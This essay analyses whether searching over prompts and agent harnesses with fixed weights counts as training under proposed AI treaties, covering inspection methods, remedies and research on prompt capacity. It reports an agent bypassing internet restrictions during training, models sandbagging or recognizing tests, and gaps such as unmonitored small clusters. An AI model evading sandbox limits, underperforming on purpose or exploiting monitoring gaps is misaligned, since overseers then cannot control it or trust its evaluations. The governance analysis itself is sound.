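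In practice, a technical body would decide how to classify harness search. Its research division could classify it as controlled, meaning allowed under monitoring, or as prohibited. In an emergency, the body's director could change the boundary immediately for 30 days, after which the US and China would both have to agree. The body would also have to deal with indirect contributions to training, such as AlphaEvolve's 1 percent cut in Gemini's training time.

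### What an inspector could observe

Scher and colleagues want inspectors at every site with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. The proposed methods include cameras, measurements of power draw and network traffic, and rerunning declared jobs to check the operator's descriptions. The table compares what these methods could reveal about a harness search and two kinds of training.

| Evidence | Harness search | Reinforcement learning | Evolution strategies on weights |
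|---|---|---|---|
| Backward passes | None | Yes | None |
| Model weights afterwards | Same | Changed | Changed |
| Repeated runs on a fixed set of tasks | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| Main output | A small file of text or code | New weights, often many gigabytes | New weights, often many gigabytes |

Heavy text generation alone would be weak evidence that a developer is running a search rather than training, because reinforcement learning also generates attempts to score. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, so generation is a quarter of the total if every token goes through one training step. If the developer discards nine out of ten attempts before training, generation rises to 77 percent. The share was even higher in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's system that learned Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training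 on it took 10¹¹, so generation was more than 99 percent of that work. Erben and colleagues, who give this example, still count all of it as training compute because the games fed directly into the weight updates.

A developer may also generate attempts on one group of machines and update the weights on another. An inspector who watched only the first group would see much the same activity as in a harness search, except that new weights would arrive periodically.

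Limits on network speed would not completely separate the cases either. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, since training with 2025 methods needs much faster links than inference. A harness search would run normally on such a network. Evolution strategies might too, because each machine can recreate the noise in an altered model from a short random seed, so the machines need to exchange little more than scores.

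The most direct check is whether the weights changed. An inspector could record a digital fingerprint of the weights at the start, then rerun a sample of later rollouts with the original model. In a harness search, the outputs should match apart from small numerical differences, while in reinforcement learning the later rollouts would come from changed weights. This check would confirm that no training took place on those machines, but it wouldn't show whether the search had produced a dangerous agent.

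To recognize a harness search, an inspector would have to read the prompts and programs. Companies also run the same tasks repeatedly to test products, but in a search the instructions or code change between rounds in response to the scores, which chip activity doesn't show. The prompts and programs may contain trade secrets and personal data, such as job applications. The inspector should also check the rollout logs, which take up roughly 40 gigabytes for 10¹⁰ tokens, at about four bytes per token. An operator that copies them elsewhere may be planning to train on them.

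A search could also run on a cluster small enough to escape the treaty's monitoring. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could perform 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days at half their maximum speed. At that rate, the laboratory search would take about a day and a half. Text generation usually uses chips less efficiently, so the search would realistically take longer, but an unmonitored cluster would still be adequate.

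### Proposed remedies and their costs

One response is to regulate what a model can do, however its developer achieved it. Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act already lets the Commission classify a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, even if its training compute is below the limit. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with research bans, one of which is to test models regularly and investigate any unexplained gains.

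Such tests would have to specify a harness. Testing the small office-work models in the standard harness would have missed most of what they could do in an optimized one. An evaluator who wants to know the upper limit of a model's ability also has to search for better harnesses, and someone might find a better one a month later. Erben and colleagues note that developers can also make models underperform on purpose, and that a model may fail a test only because the tester did not elicit its ability. Scher adds that some models now recognize when they are being tested, and concludes that test results can justify an investigation but can't provide definitive proof.

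Duties on inference would cover the search while it runs. Ansari lists twenty possible measures, including token metering, logs of agents' tool calls, rules that block certain actions and a way to suspend a running system. Metering would be the simplest way to notice a very large search. Fifteen of the measures rest on technology that commercial providers already use, but Ansari rates all twenty only on whether the technology exists. None of them is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. The laboratory search would pose a similar problem on a smaller scale, since the developer controls both the model and the records.

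Scher considers classifiers that scan prompts and outputs for forbidden research. AI companies already use such tools against other kinds of misuse, but users or models can disguise their work, and the scanning is reliable only if it covers nearly all the relevant chips. The classifiers would also have to scan a great deal of lawful activity. Scher also proposes letting chips run only approved models. This would do little against harness search if inspectors checked only the model's weights, because the search doesn't change them.

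Restrictions on research apply to the search most directly but also interfere most with ordinary work. Scher's proposals include registering research plans in advance, having AI systems review an organization's code, placing auditors in companies and rewarding whistleblowers. He estimates that criminal penalties might reduce frontier AI research to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Scher and colleagues describe research bans as controversial and normally a bad idea.

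A ban would be particularly hard to apply to harness search because so many people could do it. Scher estimates that a ban would need to cover anywhere from thousands of researchers, counting only technical staff at leading AI companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. He thinks tens of thousands is reasonable, because few people have the skills to advance frontier training. Harness search needs less specialized skill. DSPy and similar tools are free, and a coding agent can write the candidates. A ban would also have to distinguish general research agents from the many business agents that companies improve in the same way, and the code for the two may look almost identical.

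Scher also suggests acting earlier, by preventing the development of models that could automate AI research. A treaty might, for example, limit computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data and require low scores on tests of AI research. A harness search would then have a less capable model to work with. The rule would also weaken programming tools for everyone, and it would come too late for capable models whose weights are already public. The draft treaty focuses on training partly because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to contribute much to superintelligence through inference alone. Scher and colleagues accept that controls would have to cover both training and inference once a model can do so.

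After an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access in September 2026, OpenAI announced a pause in other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. A harness search for a research agent built on one of those models would have had to stop, whether or not it counted as training, because it consists of evaluation and tool-using inference. A law with the same scope would also halt much routine testing and everyday agent work.

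## Whether the search does the work of training

Legal definitions of training mostly depend on form, such as whether a process changes a model's parameters. A search with fixed weights could still serve the same function as training, or it could be closer to ordinary programming. Which it resembles more depends on the property of training being compared.

### The eight systems compared

| System | What changes | What selects | Who proposes | What persists | New tasks | Other models |
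|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptbreeder | Task prompts and mutation prompts | Accuracy on random batches | The model that answers | Prompts | New questions of the same type | No clear evidence |
| MIPROv2 | Instructions and examples | Score of the final answer | A model writes, an estimator combines | Prompts with examples | New questions of the same type | No clear evidence |
| GEPA | Prompts, sometimes code | Score | A model that reads written feedback | Prompts | New questions of the same type | Prompts from Qwen3-8B helped GPT-4.1 mini |
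| AlphaEvolve | A program | Score from running it | Gemini models | A program | Usually fits one problem | The program needs no model |
| Meta Agent Search | Agent code | Accuracy | GPT-4o | Agent code | Maths agents helped on reading, not science | Mixed |
| Meta-Harness | Harness code | Score | A coding agent that reads full traces | Harness code | Small lead on nine new datasets | Maths harness helped four new models |
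| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | Share of coding tasks solved | The agent itself | Archive of agents | Uneven across two benchmarks | Gains of 1 to 40 points |
| Hyperagents | The agent and its way of improving | Scores on several kinds of work | The agent itself | Archive of agents | Faster start on maths grading | No clear evidence |

In every row, the lasting product is text or code. AlphaEvolve's rule for scheduling jobs runs without a language model, so it is clearly not a trained version of the model that wrote it. The products in the other rows need a model to read them or work inside them every time they are used.

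The last column shows one way search differs from training. A weight update can be applied only to the model it was made for, or to a close relative with the same structure, while a prompt or harness found for one model sometimes also helps a different company's model.

### Objective, permanence and reversal

Singh and colleagues write a broad class of prompt optimizers as a single update rule:

pₜ₊₁ = Π[ pₜ ⊕ ρ(pₜ, φₜ) ]

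Here pₜ is the current prompt and φₜ is the feedback from running it. The function ρ generates a change, ⊕ applies it, and Π keeps or rejects the result. Gradient descent fits the same template if φₜ is the error on a batch of data, ρ multiplies the gradient by −α, ⊕ is addition and Π keeps every result. So the searches optimize an objective over data, as training does.

Many other activities meet that test. An engineer who adjusts a database's cache size using last month's queries also optimizes an objective over data. The test separates a search from a prompt that someone wrote without checking it, but it doesn't distinguish training from other kinds of optimization.

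Computational difficulty doesn't distinguish prompt search from training. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best text prompt of limited length for a given task is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Training a neural network to the lowest possible error is also NP-hard in general. In practice, both methods are used to find a good result rather than the best one.

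A search makes a lasting change to the system but not to the model. The software sends the winning prompt with every request, and without it the model behaves as before. For a model with 8 billion parameters, processing a 2,000-token prompt takes about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per request, unless the provider caches the result.

A test based only on whether the weights changed can give odd results. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) trains a prefix, a kind of soft prompt that the model's attention layers process as if it came from earlier tokens. The method uses a loss, data and backpropagation, as ordinary training does, yet this test would group it with editing a prompt by hand.

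The main practical argument for leaving the weights alone is often that prompt changes are easy to reverse, but a bad change can affect many people before anyone reverses it. Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, argues that companies should keep prompts under version control, release changes in stages and be able to return to an earlier version. Dingler cites a May 2025 incident in which one unreviewed change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok put politically charged content into thousands of unrelated conversations. In response, xAI announced that it would publish its prompts and require review of changes.

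Developers can also reverse training if they kept the old weights. But an engineer can delete one bad line from a prompt and keep the rest, while removing one learned behavior from trained weights is much harder. Restoring an old harness doesn't undo the effects of outputs already used elsewhere, such as rollouts the developer has used to train another model.

### How much a prompt or harness can hold

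A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, so a 2,000-token prompt holds at most about 33,200 bits, or 4 kilobytes. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, take up 16 gigabytes, nearly four million times as much. Both figures are upper limits. Readable English is predictable, so a normal prompt holds much less than 4 kilobytes, and a model doesn't use every bit of its weights efficiently.

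*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) shows how such limits affect behaviour. Suppose the vocabulary has V tokens, the user enters one token and the model answers with one. There are V^V ways to assign an answer to every possible input, but a one-token prompt can select at most V of them. By the same count, a prompt that could select any assignment would need at least V tokens, or 100,000 tokens if the vocabulary has 100,000.

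This count does not limit vectors, because they vary continuously. Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in which a single vector can select any of the V^V assignments. They also tested LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023. Its 32,000 possible one-token prompts produced 24,426 different completions, while varying a single vector produced at least 46,812.

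Scores also give a search little information. An agent's score on 500 tasks can take 501 values, so it carries at most about 9 bits, and the scores of 200 candidates carry less than 1,800 bits, or about 225 bytes. Everything else in the winning harness comes from the proposer's existing knowledge or from the task descriptions and traces it read. This may help explain why Meta-Harness did no better than independent sampling when its proposer was given only code and scores.

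Code and memory can grow beyond the limit on the prompt because the model reads only a small part of them at a time. The maths harness from Meta-Harness draws on about 535,000 solved problems. If each takes up 2 kilobytes, the collection is about 1 gigabyte, a sixteenth of the size of the 8-billion-parameter model. People assembled the problems and the search wrote only the rules for choosing among them, but the finished system can use them all. Code can also do work that the model does unreliably, such as exact counting. The context remains a bottleneck, because the model can act only on the text that the harness selects for each call.

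Putting everything into one long prompt is not a good substitute for training. Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a prompt much shorter than a task's answers won't let a transformer solve a long task that it fails without a prompt. With a prompt much longer than the task, the transformer tends to copy one answer from the prompt and give it to all queries of the same length that end in the same token. Prompts whose length grows in proportion to the answers avoid both problems. They contrast this with training, where more data and parameters generally help. Their experiments are small, and models often do well with prompts far longer than their answers, so these theorems are poor predictors of how any particular tuned prompt will perform.

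### A prompt as a temporary weight update

If a prompt affected a model exactly as a weight change does, the distinction between search and training would look artificial. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove a limited version of this equivalence in *Learning without training*. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer that gathers information from other tokens and a small neural network that processes the result.

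For some token x, let a be the attention layer's output without the prompt and a′ its output with the prompt. Let W be the first weight matrix of the small network. In the simplest case, with one block and no connections that bypass a layer, leaving out the prompt and adding the following matrix to W gives the same result:

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a confirms this. Since aᵀa = ‖a‖², the product is W(a′ − a), so (W + ΔW)a = Wa′. The update is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one. LoRA also trains low-rank updates, usually of somewhat higher rank.

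For example, let W be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and suppose the prompt changes a token's output from (2, 0) to (2, 1). Then the update ΔW has 0.5 in its lower left corner and zeros elsewhere. If the same prompt changes another token's output from (0, 2) to (1, 2), the first update has no effect on that token. The update for the second token has 0.5 in the upper right corner instead.

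The main limit of the result is that the update would have to change with every token, whereas training produces one set of weights for all inputs. Dherin and colleagues also stress that the equivalence is purely mathematical, so the model never performs the update. The equivalence holds for any prompt and any weights, even the random weights of an untrained network. A user's question can also serve as context, so if the equivalence were enough for something to count as training, every conversation would be training.

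Dherin and colleagues also describe the effect of reading one token after another as a series of gradient steps. They point out that any series of additions to a matrix can be written this way if the loss is chosen to fit, so the description alone proves little. In a special case with simplified attention and hand-picked weights, examples in the prompt have exactly the same effect as one gradient step on a standard regression problem. In their experiments on transformers trained for linear regression, the implicit updates also pointed in much the same direction as the updates from real fine-tuning on the same examples. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theorem and suggests that later work analyse models trained on language.

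Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, turn these temporary updates into a lasting edit. For each of n tokens, they record the output aᵢ without the prompt and the shift δᵢ that the prompt causes. They then calculate the single matrix that comes closest to reproducing all the shifts:

Δ = (Σ W δᵢ aᵢᵀ)(Σ aᵢ aᵢᵀ)⁻¹

For the two tokens in the example, Δ has 0.5 in the upper right and lower left corners and reproduces both shifts exactly. If a third token has output (2, 2) and the prompt doesn't shift it, the same matrix would wrongly move it to (3, 3). The best single edit for all three tokens can therefore only approximate the prompt's effect.

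The full method edits the model layer by layer and also adjusts a second set of numbers, the biases. Mazzawi and colleagues tested it on Gemma 3 1B, a small open model. The table compares the original model's accuracy when given a prompt to the edited model's accuracy without one.

| Task | Original weights with prompt (%) | Edited weights without prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100 | 100 |
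| Spanish to English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| French to English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Recalling 32 invented dictionary entries | 100 | 91 |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |

The arithmetic edits needed only ten examples. The method did much worse on capitals, and recall of the invented entries fell significantly when questions were formatted differently from those used to calculate the edit. Where the edit succeeds, a definition based on parameters would classify two systems differently even though they behave almost identically.

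### What a prompt cannot change

Dherin and colleagues proved that every prompt matches some weight update for a given token, but not that prompts can reproduce every useful weight update. Petrov and colleagues studied the second claim using prefixes, which can do everything text prompts can and more.

In an attention layer, each token divides its attention among the tokens it can see, in shares that add up to one. Let α be the share that goes to the prefix, v the information the prefix contributes, and o the output without it. Then

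new output = αv + (1 − α)o

Suppose a token gives 60 percent of its attention to one word and 40 percent to another. If a prefix takes half of the attention, the two words get 30 and 20 percent, and the ratio is still 3 to 2. The prefix can pull the output towards its own value vector v, but it can't change that ratio, whereas fine-tuning can.

Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts and prefixes can bring out or combine skills from pretraining but can't teach a completely new task. Fine-tuning only as many weights as a prefix has trained values can be enough to learn such a task, so the small number of trained values is not the only reason for this limit.

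However, the formula applies to one layer at a time. The prefix shifts the first layer's output, so later layers receive different inputs and can distribute their attention differently. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes change attention patterns significantly, and that longer prefixes change them more, although the resulting models performed poorly. Some of that change may be attention to the prefix itself, which the formula allows.

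Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, also find limits that only weight changes can overcome. They treat a trained model as a predictor that uses the prompt as evidence about which task it faces. By Bayes' rule,

P(task | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | task) × P(task)

where P(task) reflects how common the task was in pretraining. A good prompt can make a rare task very likely, but if P(task) is zero, no prompt can raise it. Real pretraining data are so broad that it is hard to say which tasks are truly absent.

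These results concern what a model can do with a given context, but a harness can do more than supply context. A prompt may be unable to teach a model to multiply long numbers reliably, but a harness can pass the numbers to a calculator. Searching over harnesses can therefore give the whole system abilities that no prompt could give the model alone.

### Generalization and failure

A prompt found by search, like a trained model, has to work on cases that weren't used to produce it. Yu and colleagues prove that a prompt's performance on sample tasks carries over to new ones if the number of sample tasks roughly exceeds the prompt's length in tokens. They also show that this requirement can't be much lower in general. A 1,000-token prompt would then need about 1,000 sample tasks, but many searches use a few hundred or fewer.

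But the bound has to cover every prompt of that length, including one that lists the answers to the development tasks. A rule in plain English can generalize from far fewer examples than the bound implies, because the model that wrote it already tends to produce sensible rules. Prompt searches often improve results on new questions of the same type, but gains from harness searches have been less consistent on unseen tasks.

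Search and training can both overfit, exploit flaws in a scorer and improve one skill at the expense of another. But a bad prompt affects only the requests that include it, whereas a bad weight update can affect everything the model does.

A harness is also vulnerable because the provider may replace the model it depends on. Dingler cites measurements in which GPT-4's accuracy on one fixed task fell from 84 to 51 percent between its March and June 2023 versions. A company that had tuned its prompt on the March version could have lost its gains without changing anything.

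### How gains move into the weights

A search with fixed weights can also be the first stage of a process that changes them. The simplest route is distillation. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) tests it on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with 494 million parameters, using six simple tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word or doubling a number. With 16 examples in its prompt, the model averaged 89.3 percent. After training to reproduce those answers without the examples, it averaged 88.0 percent, so the training preserved almost all of the prompt's benefit.

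*CoTrace* (2026) reuses complete agent runs. It alternates between searching for a better harness with the weights fixed and training the weights with the harness fixed. Its agents used Qwen3.5-9B for command-line tasks. The system normally adopts an update only if it fixes more tasks than it breaks on a set of 102. Testing the two kinds of update separately shows how much each contributes.

| Data for training the weights | Tasks solved at the start | Tasks solved at the end | Gain from harness | Gain from weights |
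|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, harness search only | 77 | 81 | 4 | Not applicable |
| Successful runs from all candidate harnesses | 77 | 86 | 9 | 0 |
| Successful runs matched to the adopted harness | 78 | 88 | 4 | 6 |
| New attempts for reinforcement learning | 78 | 90 | 5 | 7 |

Pooling runs from all the candidates supplied 149 to 308 training examples per round, but none of the resulting weight updates passed the test. The 30 to 50 runs matched to the adopted harness were more useful. A run can succeed because of a tool or instruction that the final harness lacks, and training on that run then teaches the model the wrong habits. The trained weights also did worse in other harnesses than in the one that produced their training data.

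The size of these gains is uncertain. Scores vary by about two tasks between repeated tests, and the search used the same 102 tasks to choose which updates to keep, so the final scores are probably a little too high. The split between harness and weights depends on the model. With the 4-billion-parameter version, the harness accounted for all four tasks gained with matched runs, while the weights accounted for all 12 gained with reinforcement learning.

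Skianis and Likas also had frontier models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, edit the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B directly, without training it. Each editor received 16 examples per task, could run the small model up to 50 times and was not allowed to compute gradients. This is much like a harness search, except that the editor changes weights instead of code.

Without examples, the unedited model got almost nothing right. The finished edits raised its average to between 88.5 and 93.0 percent, depending on the editor, compared with 86.5 to 88.2 percent for ordinary fine-tuning and distillation. The differences between the edits and these methods were not statistically significant. Fable's typical edit changed 8,512 numbers, or about 34 kilobytes at 32 bits each. That is roughly eight times the most information a 2,000-token prompt can hold, so prompts differ in capacity much more from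 full training than from small weight edits.

These averages overstate the editors' performance because they leave out unfinished runs. Counting every run lowers Claude Opus 5.5's average from 90.4 to 80.5 percent. The editors also knew the tasks and wrote extra examples. When they could use only the 16 examples, GPT-6 Astra's average fell from 92.6 to 81.0 percent.

The edits also depended on how the questions were worded. When the wording changed, accuracy with Fable's edits fell to 13 percent, while the original model with examples in its prompt still scored 89 percent. In a separate test, telling the editor in advance that four wordings would be scored raised average accuracy across them from 32 to 78 percent, but lowered accuracy on the original wording from 93 to 84 percent. Gemini 4 Argon's edits also reduced the model's accuracy on the other tasks by an average of 13 points, even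 when those tasks came with examples.

### Three ways to classify the search

One position is that the search is training because it has the same function. Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud (2026) describe their method in *PromptFlow* as training prompts like neural networks. It divides a prompt into sections, measures the loss on labelled examples and learns over many rounds which kind of edit, such as adding examples or shortening the text, helps which section. The best argument for this position is that the practical consequences are the same. A prompt fitted to data can overfit like a trained model and needs the same separation between development and test data. A job applicant rejected by an automated system is also no better off because the company tuned a prompt instead of the weights.

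Search resembles training less closely in what the model learns. The wrong-answer test by Melcer and colleagues suggests that prompt optimization rarely draws much from individual examples. A prompt also has far less capacity than the weights and relies mainly on skills the model already has.

Dingler takes the opposite view and classifies the search as programming. Dingler argues that using an optimizer doesn't turn software engineering into training, because the search works on readable text that engineers can specify, test and restore to an earlier version. Dingler counts soft prompts as training, mainly because nobody can read them. The argument fits a short instruction or a well-organized harness, but it is less convincing when the search produces text that is readable but makes no sense, such as the pair of dates that was one of Promptbreeder's best prompts.

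Wang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington compared harness evolution with repeated attempts on Terminal-Bench, and they doubt that most of the gains come from better harnesses. They reason that a better harness should raise the success rate on a single attempt, and in their tests harness evolution barely raised it. On this view, the search mostly uses extra computation on the current tasks and produces little lasting improvement. They make an exception for long games, and small models doing routine office work are another exception.

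A third position treats harness search as a mixed class and judges each change by how much it improves or harms the system, how widely it applies and how easily someone can undo it. *CoTrace* comes close to this in practice, although it doesn't propose a classification. It optimizes the harness and the weights for the same objective and uses the same test to accept either kind of update. The framework of Ren and colleagues, which describes an agent as a pair of weights and scaffold, also fits this position.

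The evidence fits this third position best. Search can adapt a capable model to a particular kind of work, which is one of the main uses of fine-tuning. None of the eight systems shows that search can replace pretraining, which gives the model most of the abilities that a search draws on. A harness that raises a small model's accuracy on office tasks from 31 to 80 percent should get the same testing as a fine-tuned model with that gain, but a corrected spelling in a prompt doesn't need it. The drawback is that someone has to measure the system before and after each important change, on tasks that the search did not use, and a single search can produce hundreds of versions.
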